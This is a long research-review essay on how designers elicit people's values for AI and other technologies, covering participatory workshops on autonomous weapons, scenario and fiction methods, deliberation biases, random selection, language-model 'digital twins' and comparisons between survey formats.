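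Most participants also said that they had not changed their ranking, or had not meant to. The researchers suggest that the discussion may have influenced them without their noticing. But people who dislike two options about equally may also order them differently when asked a second time. The study had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

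The similarity between the two rankings is more informative than the differences. In both, the three options in which people decide whether to attack ranked above the two in which the weapon attacks by itself.

The discussion also revealed a disagreement that the rankings could not show. Military participants and a computer vision expert all cared about reliability, but the military participants thought the 99% confidence made the system more reliable, while the expert thought it was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand. Another participant was uncomfortable with the image recognition itself, which raised concerns about privacy and surveillance.

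In Pigmans's version, participants help formulate the options, but here the researchers wrote them in advance. Participants could reject all five courses of action by ranking F first, but they could not add one of their own, such as moving the soldiers back until someone had looked behind the rock.

### Stories about the future

Both military meetings concentrated on what a machine should do. A value scenario is instead a short story about how a technology affects people over time, especially when many use it, and how it affects people who don't. Friedman and colleagues describe a project on phones for teenagers in which researchers wrote roughly 20 scenarios before they interviewed anyone.

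In one of them, a colleague tells a father that parents who don't monitor their teenagers are negligent. The father secretly installs a tracking app on his 14-year-old son's phone. The app shows nothing wrong, but he learns things about his son's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know, and he wonders whether he should tell them. When the son finds out, he throws the phone away, and their relationship never fully recovers.

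The story shows how one parent's choice can put pressure on another, which people would be unlikely to mention if asked to rate the app's features. But the writer controls the ending, and if the app had helped the father find his son after an accident, readers might have thought more about safety than trust. A scenario written by designers is therefore more useful for starting a discussion than as evidence of what anyone values.

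Participants can also write the stories themselves. In another project, researchers asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who dealt with them, to write about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wrote that he would use his phone to record the police "when they choose to harass me". A young woman thought that carrying a phone would protect her when she hitched rides. Almost any designer would have listed safety as a value, but without these stories might have assumed that it meant a button for calling the police.

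A design fiction is a story about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, deliberately left theirs unfinished. In "The Nanny Bot", two parents returning to work order a robot to look after their baby for an hour or two at the end of the day. They copy their friends' choices from the shop's website and start to change them, looking at options such as personality, skin colour and gender. The story breaks off there, and participants fill in the missing part.

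Liao and Muller tried their unfinished stories in interviews and writing tasks with six volunteers, and in a short group workshop. In interviews, the researcher could ask about the reasons for each choice. People who wrote alone said more about what happened afterwards. The workshop group listed the features that the shop should let customers choose, so members could include what each of them cared about without having to agree on one robot.

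The stories included familiar values such as accountability and trust, but also family tradition and the child's social development, which a general list could easily leave out. Participants differed greatly on how much privacy and autonomy the robot should have. There were too few volunteers to tell how common such answers would be.

People can also reject the choice that an unfinished story presents. In another story, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robots and migrant workers. Participants objected to the choice and suggested alternatives, such as having people pick the most expensive varieties and robots pick the rest. The experts on autonomous weapons had much less room for this kind of answer because they had to rank a fixed set of options.

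### Asking how to use a technology

Guidance ethics focuses more on what people can do about their concerns. Verbeek and Tijink (2019), in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, describe a three-phase workshop that they developed with Dutch companies, government bodies and care organisations. Participants first discuss a particular technology in a particular place, such as a feeding robot in a home for disabled people, until an interested outsider could understand it. Next they list the people involved and the possible effects, good and bad, without yet judging how likely or desirable the effects are. They also name the values at stake. Finally, they look for changes to the technology, its surroundings and the way people use it.

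Verbeek and Tijink recommend inviting 10 to 30 people, preferably with the power to act on the results, and putting no more than 15 in any one group. Participants in one workshop discussed software that a hospital in Utrecht had tested to predict whether a psychiatric patient would become aggressive. Some feared that psychiatrists would trust it blindly. One suggestion was to hide the software's estimate until the psychiatrist had entered their own. Another was a "red button" that would let patients or those close to them have the estimate ignored if they thought it was wrong. Staff could also learn to explain the software, as they would an MRI scan.

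A meeting that looked only for design requirements might have produced the first suggestion and missed the other two. The approach also lets participants raise benefits. A feeding robot may reduce human contact, but it can also give someone back the dignity of eating alone. People who know the technology can mention details that nobody else would think of. For example, users of the feeding robot also scratched their heads with its arm, so it needed to be easy to wash.

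Verbeek and Tijink want participants to ask how to use a technology well before they ask whether to use it at all, though they accept that the answer may be "not at all". But a patient who thinks no software should predict her behaviour may find it hard to say so in a meeting about how to introduce such software, especially if most of the people with the power to act already want it. According to *Postphenomenology and Ethics*, guidance ethics takes its moral content from the people who follow it. If patients are missing, the method has no separate standard to make up for their absence.

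### Starting from what went wrong

People who already use a system can describe its effects from experience. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models in their work. The organisers recruited them through personal academic networks. Two weeks before the workshops, participants received a diary for recording occasions when a model's answer did not fit the situation. It had questions about what they had wanted, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped.

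The participants then met in four small groups, each for about three hours. They discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, and then the value at stake. The organisers deliberately gave them no list of values and asked them to stay close to the situation and avoid broad terms such as fairness and autonomy.

Some diary entries described invented sources and faulty computer code. Others described problems that a designer would have struggled to predict. One researcher asked about anti-slavery movements and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on dealing with distress among the people in their study. The reply included an objection that excluding people in a mental health crisis did not fit research based on lived experience. This researcher's group later set the goal of working with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly".

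Participants named values including scientific integrity, reliability, intellectual humility and consistent methods, as well as personal commitments such as sustainability and human care. These are more specific than many of the words in the Australian list, perhaps because participants started from their own experience and had no examples to copy. Without a list, however, they often struggled to connect an incident to a value, and then to turn the value into a change in the interface.

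In the second half, the groups used pictures and metaphors to imagine how they would like to deal with the model. One participant compared dealing with it to herding goats, some of which wander off for no clear reason. Participants proposed sliders for balancing values, a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, and daily limits on use. Some thought the right response to a bad answer was to stop using the model for that task, a view that a designer would have missed by asking only how to improve the answers.

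Diaries work only for problems that users notice. A researcher who never checks a reference will not record that the model invented it. Diaries also leave out indirect stakeholders, such as people whose history is missing from the model's answers. These people may never see the conversation, so somebody would have to invite them separately.

### Recording disagreement

Organisers can lose much of what they learned at a meeting if they report only a combined ranking. Suppose 12 people rank six options, and the organisers add up the positions each option receives. If six people put an option first and six put it last, its total is 6 × 1 + 6 × 6 = 42. If six put it third and six put it fourth, the total is the same, 6 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 42. The combined ranking therefore hides the fact that half the participants in the first case like the option least, while nobody in the second case feels strongly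 about it.

A group can also lose views when it has to narrow its work. Arzberger and colleagues asked each group to choose one kind of problem for the second half of the workshop. This made the task manageable, but a group could easily drop a concern that only one person had raised. Verbeek and Tijink advise participants to keep the "less relevant" values in mind after choosing the main ones, which is easier if someone has written them down.

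The most useful record includes each person's position, the value behind it, and what would change their mind. In the weapons study, a test under realistic conditions might have helped the computer vision expert and the soldiers agree on whether 99% confidence was enough. It would not have resolved one participant's objection to being watched, which a more accurate system might have made stronger.

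## Who is missing from stakeholder meetings, and how does a meeting change what people say?

A record of a meeting contains only what the people in the room said, so designers who rely on it can go wrong in two ways. They may miss the views of affected people who stayed away, and those who came may have spoken differently because of the other participants, the moderator or the handout. These problems need different remedies, because a skilled moderator can't speak for absent patients, and even a representative group may follow its most confident member.

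### Empty seats

Sometimes affected people are not invited because nobody thought of them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors take clinical notes. Its indirect stakeholders include patients and their families, carers and insurers.

In other cases, organisers know whom they want but can't easily reach them. Ethics approval and a deadline kept serving soldiers out of the Australian meeting on military systems. For *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum surveyed staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They could not collect personal information such as email addresses, so they sent an anonymous link to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on. Of the 239 people who gave usable answers, 227 were men. The researchers didn't know how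 many people had received the link, so they couldn't work out how many had declined.

Others, such as officers and campaigners in a polarised debate, may refuse to attend because they fear being labelled for it. Attending also takes time and money. A COPD patient who gets breathless on the stairs may turn down an evening meeting that a retired engineer would enjoy.

### What random selection and payment improve

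One remedy is to invite people by lottery. In 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on cutting emissions, wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people volunteered. A second lottery picked 110 of them who together resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and concern about climate change. Members received £150 for each weekend, plus expenses.

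This procedure prevents campaigners from filling the room and organisers from picking people they know. Payment helps those who would otherwise lose a day's wages. But about 94% of the letters produced no volunteer, and the second lottery can balance only characteristics that the organisers have measured. It can select enough people without degrees, but only from those willing to spend weekends discussing climate policy.

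South Korea had more success in 2017 with a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, study balanced material, discuss it and answer again. Of 20,006 people surveyed, 5,981 were willing to take part. The organisers chose 500, and 471 stayed to the end. Nearly all the losses came before the first meeting.

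The political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed people who had declined invitations to three such events in Belgium. Some had other commitments. Others felt they knew too little, disliked speaking in public, distrusted politics or expected the event to change nothing. Paying people to attend would do little to address most of these reasons. People who think nobody will listen may also hold views about an AI system that the volunteers don't share.

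Random selection can also miss minority groups when a meeting is small. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that 17 randomly chosen people include none of its members is 0.95^17, or about 42%. With 110 people, it is about 0.4%. Designers who can hold only a small meeting and want to identify values would do better to seek out the people most at risk. Random selection makes more sense when they want to know how much weight the public gives each value.

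### Who speaks and who goes along

People who attend don't all have the same influence. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five and had each group choose a rule for distributing income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. When men outnumbered women and the majority decided, women typically spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, and when groups with many women decided by majority.

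Occupation can also matter. In mock juries that Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues ran in the 1950s, jurors with higher-status jobs spoke more and had more influence. A nurse who disagrees with three surgeons about an AI system may be at a disadvantage both for being outnumbered and for having a lower-status job.

The discussion leader also affects the result. In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe held nationwide meetings on how to spend expected oil money, and researchers assigned the leaders at random. Differences between leaders accounted for about a third of the variation in what the meetings concluded. If one facilitator runs every workshop in a study, researchers can't tell how much of the agreement between workshops is due to her.

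A good facilitator also notices who has stopped talking. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) advise organisers to treat silence as a reason to pause and check that everyone can still be heard. This is sensible, but they give no measurements of how well it works.

People may also say things they don't believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one ally gave the right answer, participants conformed roughly a quarter as often. They also conformed much less when they could write their answers down privately. Questions about values have no obviously right answer, so the size of these effects may be different, but the effect of an ally is still a good reason to invite at least two people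 from any group likely to be in the minority.

Anonymous writing, as in the Group Decision Room, removes much of this pressure. But nobody can hear a patient describe what a flare-up feels like, or take her aside to ask what she meant. Organisers can combine the formats by having people write down their concerns anonymously, discuss them face to face, and then rank them in private.

### Do groups drift to extremes?

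People who already agree often end up with more extreme views after talking to one another, which psychologists call group polarisation. They hear new arguments mainly for the side they already favour, and people don't want to seem half-hearted. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about 60 people into discussion groups, each drawn entirely from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. In the Colorado Springs groups, average support for an international climate treaty fell from about 5 to about 3 on a ten-point scale after discussion. In the Boulder groups, it started above 9 and rose slightly.

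Moderated discussion rules can counteract polarisation in like-minded groups. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found this in *Samtal om svenskan*, a study of groups discussing the Swedish language in Finland. In another experiment, on immigration, people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when everyone in their group had started with similar views.

Groups can also become more moderate when they discuss money. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. *Deliberation in group decisions*, which appears to report the same experiment, found that discussion moderated people's preferences in all conditions, including groups made up entirely of selfish participants. But social pressure can also cause moderation, since few people like to argue aloud for keeping money from refugees.

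The broadest evidence comes from 21 deliberative polls. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn analysed 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more alike, move to extremes or adopt the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, so he has an interest in this result, but the result fits the Finnish findings. Deliberative polls have balanced materials and trained moderators, and don't ask groups for a joint verdict, whereas the Colorado groups had to try to reach one. Most design workshops have fewer safeguards, so their organisers can't assume they will get the same result.

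### When is a changed answer a mistake?

The Korean poll on nuclear power shows how a stable average can hide a large change.

| | Resume building | Halt | Undecided | Share for resuming among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After studying the material | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After three days of discussion | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

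*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used the last column as its benchmark, and the figures in it barely change during the discussion. A researcher who looked only at that column would conclude that three days of talking had achieved almost nothing, although most of the undecided people had made up their minds.

Whether such a change is an error depends first on what the designers want to know. Any influence of the meeting distorts the answer if they want to know what patients value today, but the meeting is meant to change patients' views if the designers want to know what patients would value once they understood the COPD app.

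Even then, the cause of the change matters. A patient may at first want the app to send her to the doctor at the slightest sign of trouble, then accept a higher threshold after learning that unneeded visits delay other people's appointments. It is fair to call her new answer her considered view if she can explain this reason and gives the same answer in private a month later, but not if she gave way because a lung specialist sighed at her.

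Organisers can test how a meeting changes people's answers by assigning participants to several groups at random and giving every group the same information. If the groups' answers shift in different directions, their members or facilitators are probably responsible. Another group that reads the material without meeting would show how much reading alone changes people's answers.

It is best to report participants' answers from both before and after the meeting, because most people who use the app will never have attended one and may reject a threshold that participants came to accept after a day of explanation.

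### How lists and scenarios steer answers

Biased materials can push every group in the same direction, so agreement between groups doesn't rule out bias. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987) asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When people answered in their own words, 2.4% named pollution, the quality of public schools or one of two other problems. When the question listed those four problems, 60% chose one of them, although they could still name something else.

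A printed list of values could easily have the same effect. But open questions have their own bias. People mention what comes to mind, and may leave out safety because it seems too obvious. Organisers can ask the open question first, record the values people name, and then show the list. The reverse order doesn't work, because participants can't forget the list once they have seen it.

Scenarios are harder to check because people can read the same words differently. In the survey by Verdiesen and colleagues, a drone protects a military convoy near Mosul, Iraq. It detects a vehicle approaching at high speed behind a mountain range, sees four people with weapon-shaped objects, and recognises the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four people, along with five children playing nearby.

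Some respondents read that a human operated the drone, others that it was autonomous, and others that it was autonomous and weighed the pros and cons before attacking. They then rated nine statements, one for each value the researchers had chosen, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Besides the ministry staff, 294 civilians took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

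| Average rating | Ministry staff, human-operated | Ministry staff, autonomous | Online civilians, human-operated | Online civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | about 30 | about 30 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone, but they disagreed about blame. A critic later objected that the scenario was not neutral, because soldiers who had served abroad might feel threatened as soon as they read about a fast car behind a mountain, while the average Dutch person would find the scene remote.

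The objection is reasonable but only partly fits this survey. The civilians in the second sample were online workers, not a sample of the Dutch public, and 90 of the 239 ministry staff were also civilians. The objection matters much less for comparisons within a group, because everyone in the group read about the same mountain scenario. It is a serious problem for comparisons between the groups, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. The difference in blame could reflect different values, experiences of war or readings of the statement. Someone who disagrees that the drone is to blame may blame its commander or nobody.

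The researchers later acknowledged that anxiety, one of the values they chose, is an emotion and not a moral value, and that they had not tested whether their questions measured what they intended. All three versions end with five dead children, which probably affected every answer.

A facilitator can influence what people say without noticing. Perez Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov (2017), in *When AI goes to war*, showed invented news reports about autonomous weapons to two "youth juries" with 30 members in all, aged 16 and 17. The jurors kept returning to the fear that robots would get out of control and destroy humanity. The researchers attributed this to popular stories such as *Frankenstein*, because they believed that neither the reports nor the investigators had suggested it. But one report described drones that people could do little to stop, and the facilitator had mentioned that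 drones might become uncontrollable. The jurors may have introduced the destruction of humanity themselves, but the loss of control had already been suggested to them. Publishing the facilitator's script would let readers judge such claims.

### Consultation as cover

Some people stay away because they suspect the organisers have already decided. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism because people who are only asked for their views have no assurance that anyone will act on them. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, where companies use people's involvement to make a system look legitimate.

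Organisers who need public support for autonomous weapons have a reason to invite people who are likely to give it, and to leave the question of whether to build the weapons off the agenda. This risk exists even when researchers mean well. Perez Vallejos and colleagues wanted to bring young people into the debate, but also hoped that their research would help industry "position their products". Most of the youth jurors thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. One conclusion of the 2023 proposal for value sensitive design of autonomous weapons was that the method could help gain public support for developing them.

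Sloane and colleagues propose that companies recognise participation as work and pay for it, and that researchers keep a public database of cases where participation failed. Organisers can also hold the meeting before the main decisions and publish a list of what participants can still change, including whether to build the system. Afterwards, they can explain why each recommendation was accepted or rejected.

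A public promise to participants does not guarantee that their proposals will be adopted. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 randomly selected members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he later rejected some and the government weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account. The promise did at least give them a standard for judging the government.

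### Can language models fill the empty seats?

Some researchers and companies instruct language models to answer as absent people would, because models are always available. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, object that replacing participants conflicts with the reasons for involving them, which are representation, inclusion and understanding. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that models preserve the attitudes of the period their training data comes from. Even if a model imitated a patient accurately, the patient would still have no say.

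So far, models are not very accurate at predicting how a particular person would answer. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Twins based on only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers hardly improved this score. They did help the twins reflect differences between people, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20.

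The twins were more accurate for richer and better educated people, who are often the easiest to get to a meeting. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. Designers who used the twins to find out what people think of an AI system would therefore probably get too favourable an answer.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) helps explain why adding detail doesn't solve the problem. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real people in the European Social Survey, including their personal values, and compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but in the simulated answers they produced variation equal to 62% of the total human variation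 with one model and 47% with another. The models answered as if a person's values and circumstances almost determined what that person would say. Real people with the same profile differ much more, and asking the model again restored little of that variety.

Simulations can also sound like an outsider's idea of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants. When a model answered as a person with impaired vision, its replies were often closer to sighted people's imitations of such a person than to the answers of people with impaired vision. One reply to a question about immigration mentioned being unable to see the border. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may avoid this mistake.

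Newer models still have trouble with opinions. Jang and colleagues tested six, including GPT-6-sol, on eight policy questions from Korean national surveys. When GPT-6-sol simulated 640 Koreans, their answers differed from those of real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, the simulation got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties.

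The simulated people also debated in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. But when the researchers ran the same simulations without showing participants anyone else's arguments, five of the six models ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the debates, so the apparent persuasion mostly didn't depend on the other participants.

The researchers then simulated 498 people surveyed for the Shin-Kori poll. At the start, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% among the real participants. After the debate, a majority of the simulated participants favoured halting construction in all six models, while the real panel favoured resuming it.

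Suchecki and Florès think simulations can at least compare large groups, but results from the eight Korean questions suggest otherwise. In the nuclear simulation, where the profiles included party affiliation, the models usually identified which of two groups was more in favour when the real difference was large. Simulations may therefore work better on questions where people divide along party lines. Designers can't rely on this for a new health app, because the parties may have no position on it.

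Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments, though they had no data to test whether the arguments reflect real people's perspectives. An organiser could run a simulated debate before settling the guest list for a meeting. If it produced an argument about relatives who look after a COPD patient at night, and no such relative was on the list, the organiser could invite one.

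## Do the methods agree when put to the same question?

Designers who read the news, analyse a forum and hold a meeting may end up with three different lists of values. The differences may come from the methods themselves, or from using each method with different people or on a different question. Researchers can find out which by using several methods on the same question. Few have done so, and the best examples concern self-driving cars and military systems.

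### Four formats, five questions

Chng, Plananska and Cheah (2023), in *Comparison of travel attitude study methods using online tools*, asked 320 people in Singapore the same five questions about self-driving public transport. They used an online survey, a chatbot on a messaging app, a focus group on a video call and a group chat on a messaging app. The answers were broadly the same with all four methods. People were cautiously excited about sharing self-driving vehicles, but worried about safety and unsure how the vehicles would be introduced.

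This suggests the format has little effect on the answers when the questions stay the same. But the researchers wrote the questions, which limited how far the answers could diverge. Members of the group chats also hardly responded to one another, so the chats may have worked more like separate surveys than a discussion.

Chen and Tomblin (2021), in *Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion*, compared ordinary surveys, organised public discussions and Reddit posts about self-driving cars, using a new text-analysis tool on the posts. This comparison was more demanding because people on Reddit choose their own questions. The Reddit posts added information about issues that surveys had already found, and revealed the opinions of smaller groups with specialised knowledge or an unusual point of view.

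They concluded that social media can complement surveys. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of Public Opinion toward Chinese Technology Companies on Reddit* (2022) adopts their argument that even a biased group of users can be useful, since it may raise issues that conventional studies overlook. This argument is convincing for identifying values but much less so for ranking them, especially as software errors can create differences between Reddit and survey results that don't exist among the people themselves.

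### What each source adds about self-driving cars

Public forums give people time to learn about a technology before they judge it. In the summer of 2019, more than 300 people attended day-long forums on self-driving vehicles in Boston, Buffalo, Phoenix and Washington. The organisers chose them from a pool of applicants to reflect each region's population, offered them $100 and sent them background information. Participants watched short videos, talked in small groups and filled in worksheets.

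An analysis published by George Washington University found that participants expected self-driving vehicles to improve many parts of their travel but also to raise costs. They disagreed about whether the vehicles would reduce the harm from accidents. They were most comfortable with cars that help a driver who stays in charge. Their discomfort rose sharply at the next level of automation, where the car drives itself but may suddenly ask the person to take over. One participant preferred fully autonomous vehicles to "these halfway things". A survey that asked only about "self-driving cars" would not have revealed this distinction.

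Open survey questions are quicker to answer but still let people use their own words. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analysed responses from 4,860 people in the UK and 1,890 in the US, who were asked what came to mind about self-driving vehicles and why companies should or shouldn't develop them. People wrote an average of 27 words in total. Safety was prominent, more often as a worry than as a hope.

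Safety came up in Singapore, at the US forums, in these written answers and in the Facebook comments from New Zealand. Designers can be confident that it belongs on their list, though they could have included it without these four studies. The studies are more useful for what they add to the list, such as the cost of travel or the danger of a sudden handover.

Surveys can also appear to disagree about how common a concern is. In the European survey, 32% of respondents expected self-driving vehicles to take over professional drivers' jobs (*An acceptance divergence?*). In an American survey, about 85% expected job losses in ride-hailing, ride-sharing and delivery work (UC San Diego, *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*).

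The American figure covers more kinds of work, and people can expect job losses without caring about them, so the difference doesn't establish that Americans are nearly three times as worried. How each survey asked about jobs could also matter, because more people will usually agree with a stated effect than pick it from a list. A question about fairness might be more revealing. In the American survey, more than 46% thought self-driving vehicles would widen the income gap, and about 6% thought they would narrow it.

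### When it costs nothing to care

Survey results on military systems differ just as much. A 2019 Ipsos poll in 26 countries found that 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. A 2023 survey of 1,980 Australians found that only 33% opposed developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target, while 54% supported it and 13% didn't know.

The Australian figure of 33% also combines two kinds of opponent. Only 8% were against the technology even if it was better than humans at finding and striking targets. The other 25%, about three quarters of the opponents, were against it *unless* it was better, so evidence of better performance might change their minds.

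A direct question also lets people support every value at once, without giving up speed to get human control or spending more to get reliability. This can lead to hypothetical bias, a difference between what people say in an imagined situation and what they choose when the consequences are real. Economists often measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of this kind and found a median ratio of 1.35, so in a typical comparison the hypothetical amount was about a third higher than the real one. Some of the differences were much larger.

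Participatory value evaluation tries to make such answers more realistic by limiting what people can choose. Participants see the options a decision-maker is considering and what each would do, then choose a combination within a budget and explain their choices in writing. Researchers developed the method for public policy, and about 30,000 Dutch people used it to advise their government on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions.

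### Designing a submarine and a drone

The Australian survey applied the method to military technology. Its design options came from the anonymous online meeting held by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. Participants came from an online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population by age, gender and education. The budget let participants choose at most about a quarter of what was on offer.

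The first task was to improve an underwater vessel that clears mines. By default, it could detonate a mine by itself if it had identified it with 99% confidence. People could move four sliders to add human control, better sensors, more batteries or more parts from Australia and its allies. Each slider had four positions, and the first left the vessel as it was.

On the slider for human control, 31% of participants chose the first position and 61% chose the second, which required the vessel to ask permission when it was less than 99% certain. Only 6% wanted it always to ask permission, and 1% also wanted a person to monitor it every hour. By comparison, 25% chose one of the two highest positions for locally sourced parts.

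The second task was to improve a drone that could find and bomb targets by itself, and that hit the intended target in 98% of cases. This time, people could only accept or reject a feature.

| Feature of the drone | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Limits on where it can operate | 26% |
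| A clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Ability to fly in a swarm | 10% |

To find groups with different priorities, the researchers used latent class cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their choices. It compares solutions with different numbers of groups and favours the one that fits the data well without unnecessary groups.

For the submarine, the method found four groups. The largest (69% of participants) improved everything a little. A second group (15%) put most of its budget into reliability and added almost no human control. A third (8%) put human control well ahead of everything else. The last group (9%) left nearly everything unchanged. Its members may have been satisfied with the vessel, may have had trouble with the sliders, or may not have taken the survey seriously.

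For the drone, participants fell into three groups. In the largest (58% of participants), nobody chose human-assisted decisions. In the second (23%), everyone chose emergency communications, and 42% also chose human-assisted decisions. In the third (19%), almost everyone chose human-assisted decisions and nobody chose emergency communications.

The published percentages suggest that most people who oppose autonomous weapons did not choose as much human control as they could, though a designer might expect them to. For the submarine, only about one in eight opponents belonged to the group that put human control first. For the drone, about half of them were in the group where nobody chose human-assisted decisions.

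### The reasons behind the choices

Two researchers separately developed codes from the written explanations of the first 300 participants, compared their codebooks and agreed on a final version, which they applied to the explanations of 700 participants. Most of their original codes were the same or similar, which supports the list of themes but doesn't show how often the two researchers would have given the same answer the same code.

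Many people who added little human control to the submarine said they cared about safety and expected better sensors to provide it. Others thought a mistake deep underwater was unlikely to hurt anyone. People often wanted a human involved with the drone because it would carry bombs over places where people live. One participant wanted to be sure the target "isn't a party boat or something".

The explanations also revealed values the researchers had not expected. They had included video recordings mainly for accountability, but participants seldom gave that reason. Many wanted to check that the drone had hit the right target or to settle disputes about what had happened, and others wanted to improve its performance. Participants also cared about getting the machines back, which was not mentioned in any of the options. Some wanted a submarine that could return home with its equipment, while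 others worried about it falling into enemy hands.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers values directly from choices. A designer who saw only the 40% figure would have counted it as support for accountability and might have built a recording system for military investigators. Someone who wants the public to be able to check for war crimes would need the recordings to be open to the public too.

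### What an unchosen feature means

In the survey, 28% of participants chose human-assisted decisions for a bombing drone. Participants chose an average of only 1.9 of the seven features, and if they had picked that many at random, about the same share would have chosen each feature. Human-assisted decisions were therefore about as popular as the average feature at the price offered. The result doesn't show that the other 72% don't value human control over the drone.

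The price can determine the result. Suppose a participant has a budget of 10 and scores each feature by how important it is to her.

| Feature | Importance to her | Original price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-assisted decisions | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Emergency communications | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Video recordings | 5 | 4 | 4 |

At the original prices, she can buy either human-assisted decisions alone, for a total importance of 9, or the other two features, which together cost 9 and have a total importance of 11. She chooses the other two and leaves out the feature she cares about most. When the price of human-assisted decisions falls to 5, she can combine them with emergency communications for a total importance of 15. Her values have not changed, but a table of results would show her switching sides in the debate.

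The Australian researchers set their prices with the help of experts to make the choices realistic. This is useful to a designer who will face similar costs, but if the real costs differ, the results can't show what people would choose. Researchers could address this by varying the prices at random between participants and measuring how much demand for each feature depends on its price.

The default design matters too. Participants received an autonomous drone and had to pay to involve a human. If the standard drone had asked for permission and autonomy had cost extra, more of them would probably have kept the human. Participants were also told that the autonomous drone hit its intended target in 98% of cases, and someone who doubted that figure might have wanted more control.

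The form of the question also makes the two machines hard to compare. The submarine task had sliders that let participants add a little human control, whereas the drone task offered it only as a single feature. In the submarine task, 69% of participants added at least some control, compared with 28% in the drone task, but their written reasons suggest that they cared more about controlling the drone, which drops bombs, than the submarine, which clears mines.

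Opponents could not use any of the seven features to say that nobody should build the drone. They could choose human-assisted decisions, buy something else or leave the drone as it was, but researchers could easily misread all three choices. Researchers therefore still need to ask the direct question, even though people give up nothing by answering it.

A budget makes participants choose between values, which is better than letting them support everything. But it doesn't completely remove hypothetical bias, because they are spending imaginary money on machines they will probably never encounter. Researchers would have to observe decisions with real consequences to find out whether people would make the same choices in reality.

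### Would people give the same answer tomorrow?

Methods can also appear to disagree because people's answers vary from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They were less consistent when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

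Even this much instability can make two good methods look inconsistent. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a two-option question and gives it 85% of the time. If researchers ask the question twice, about 72% of people will give their usual answer both times (0.85 × 0.85), and about 2% will give the other answer both times (0.15 × 0.15). About a quarter will therefore give two different answers, even though the method and their underlying views are the same.

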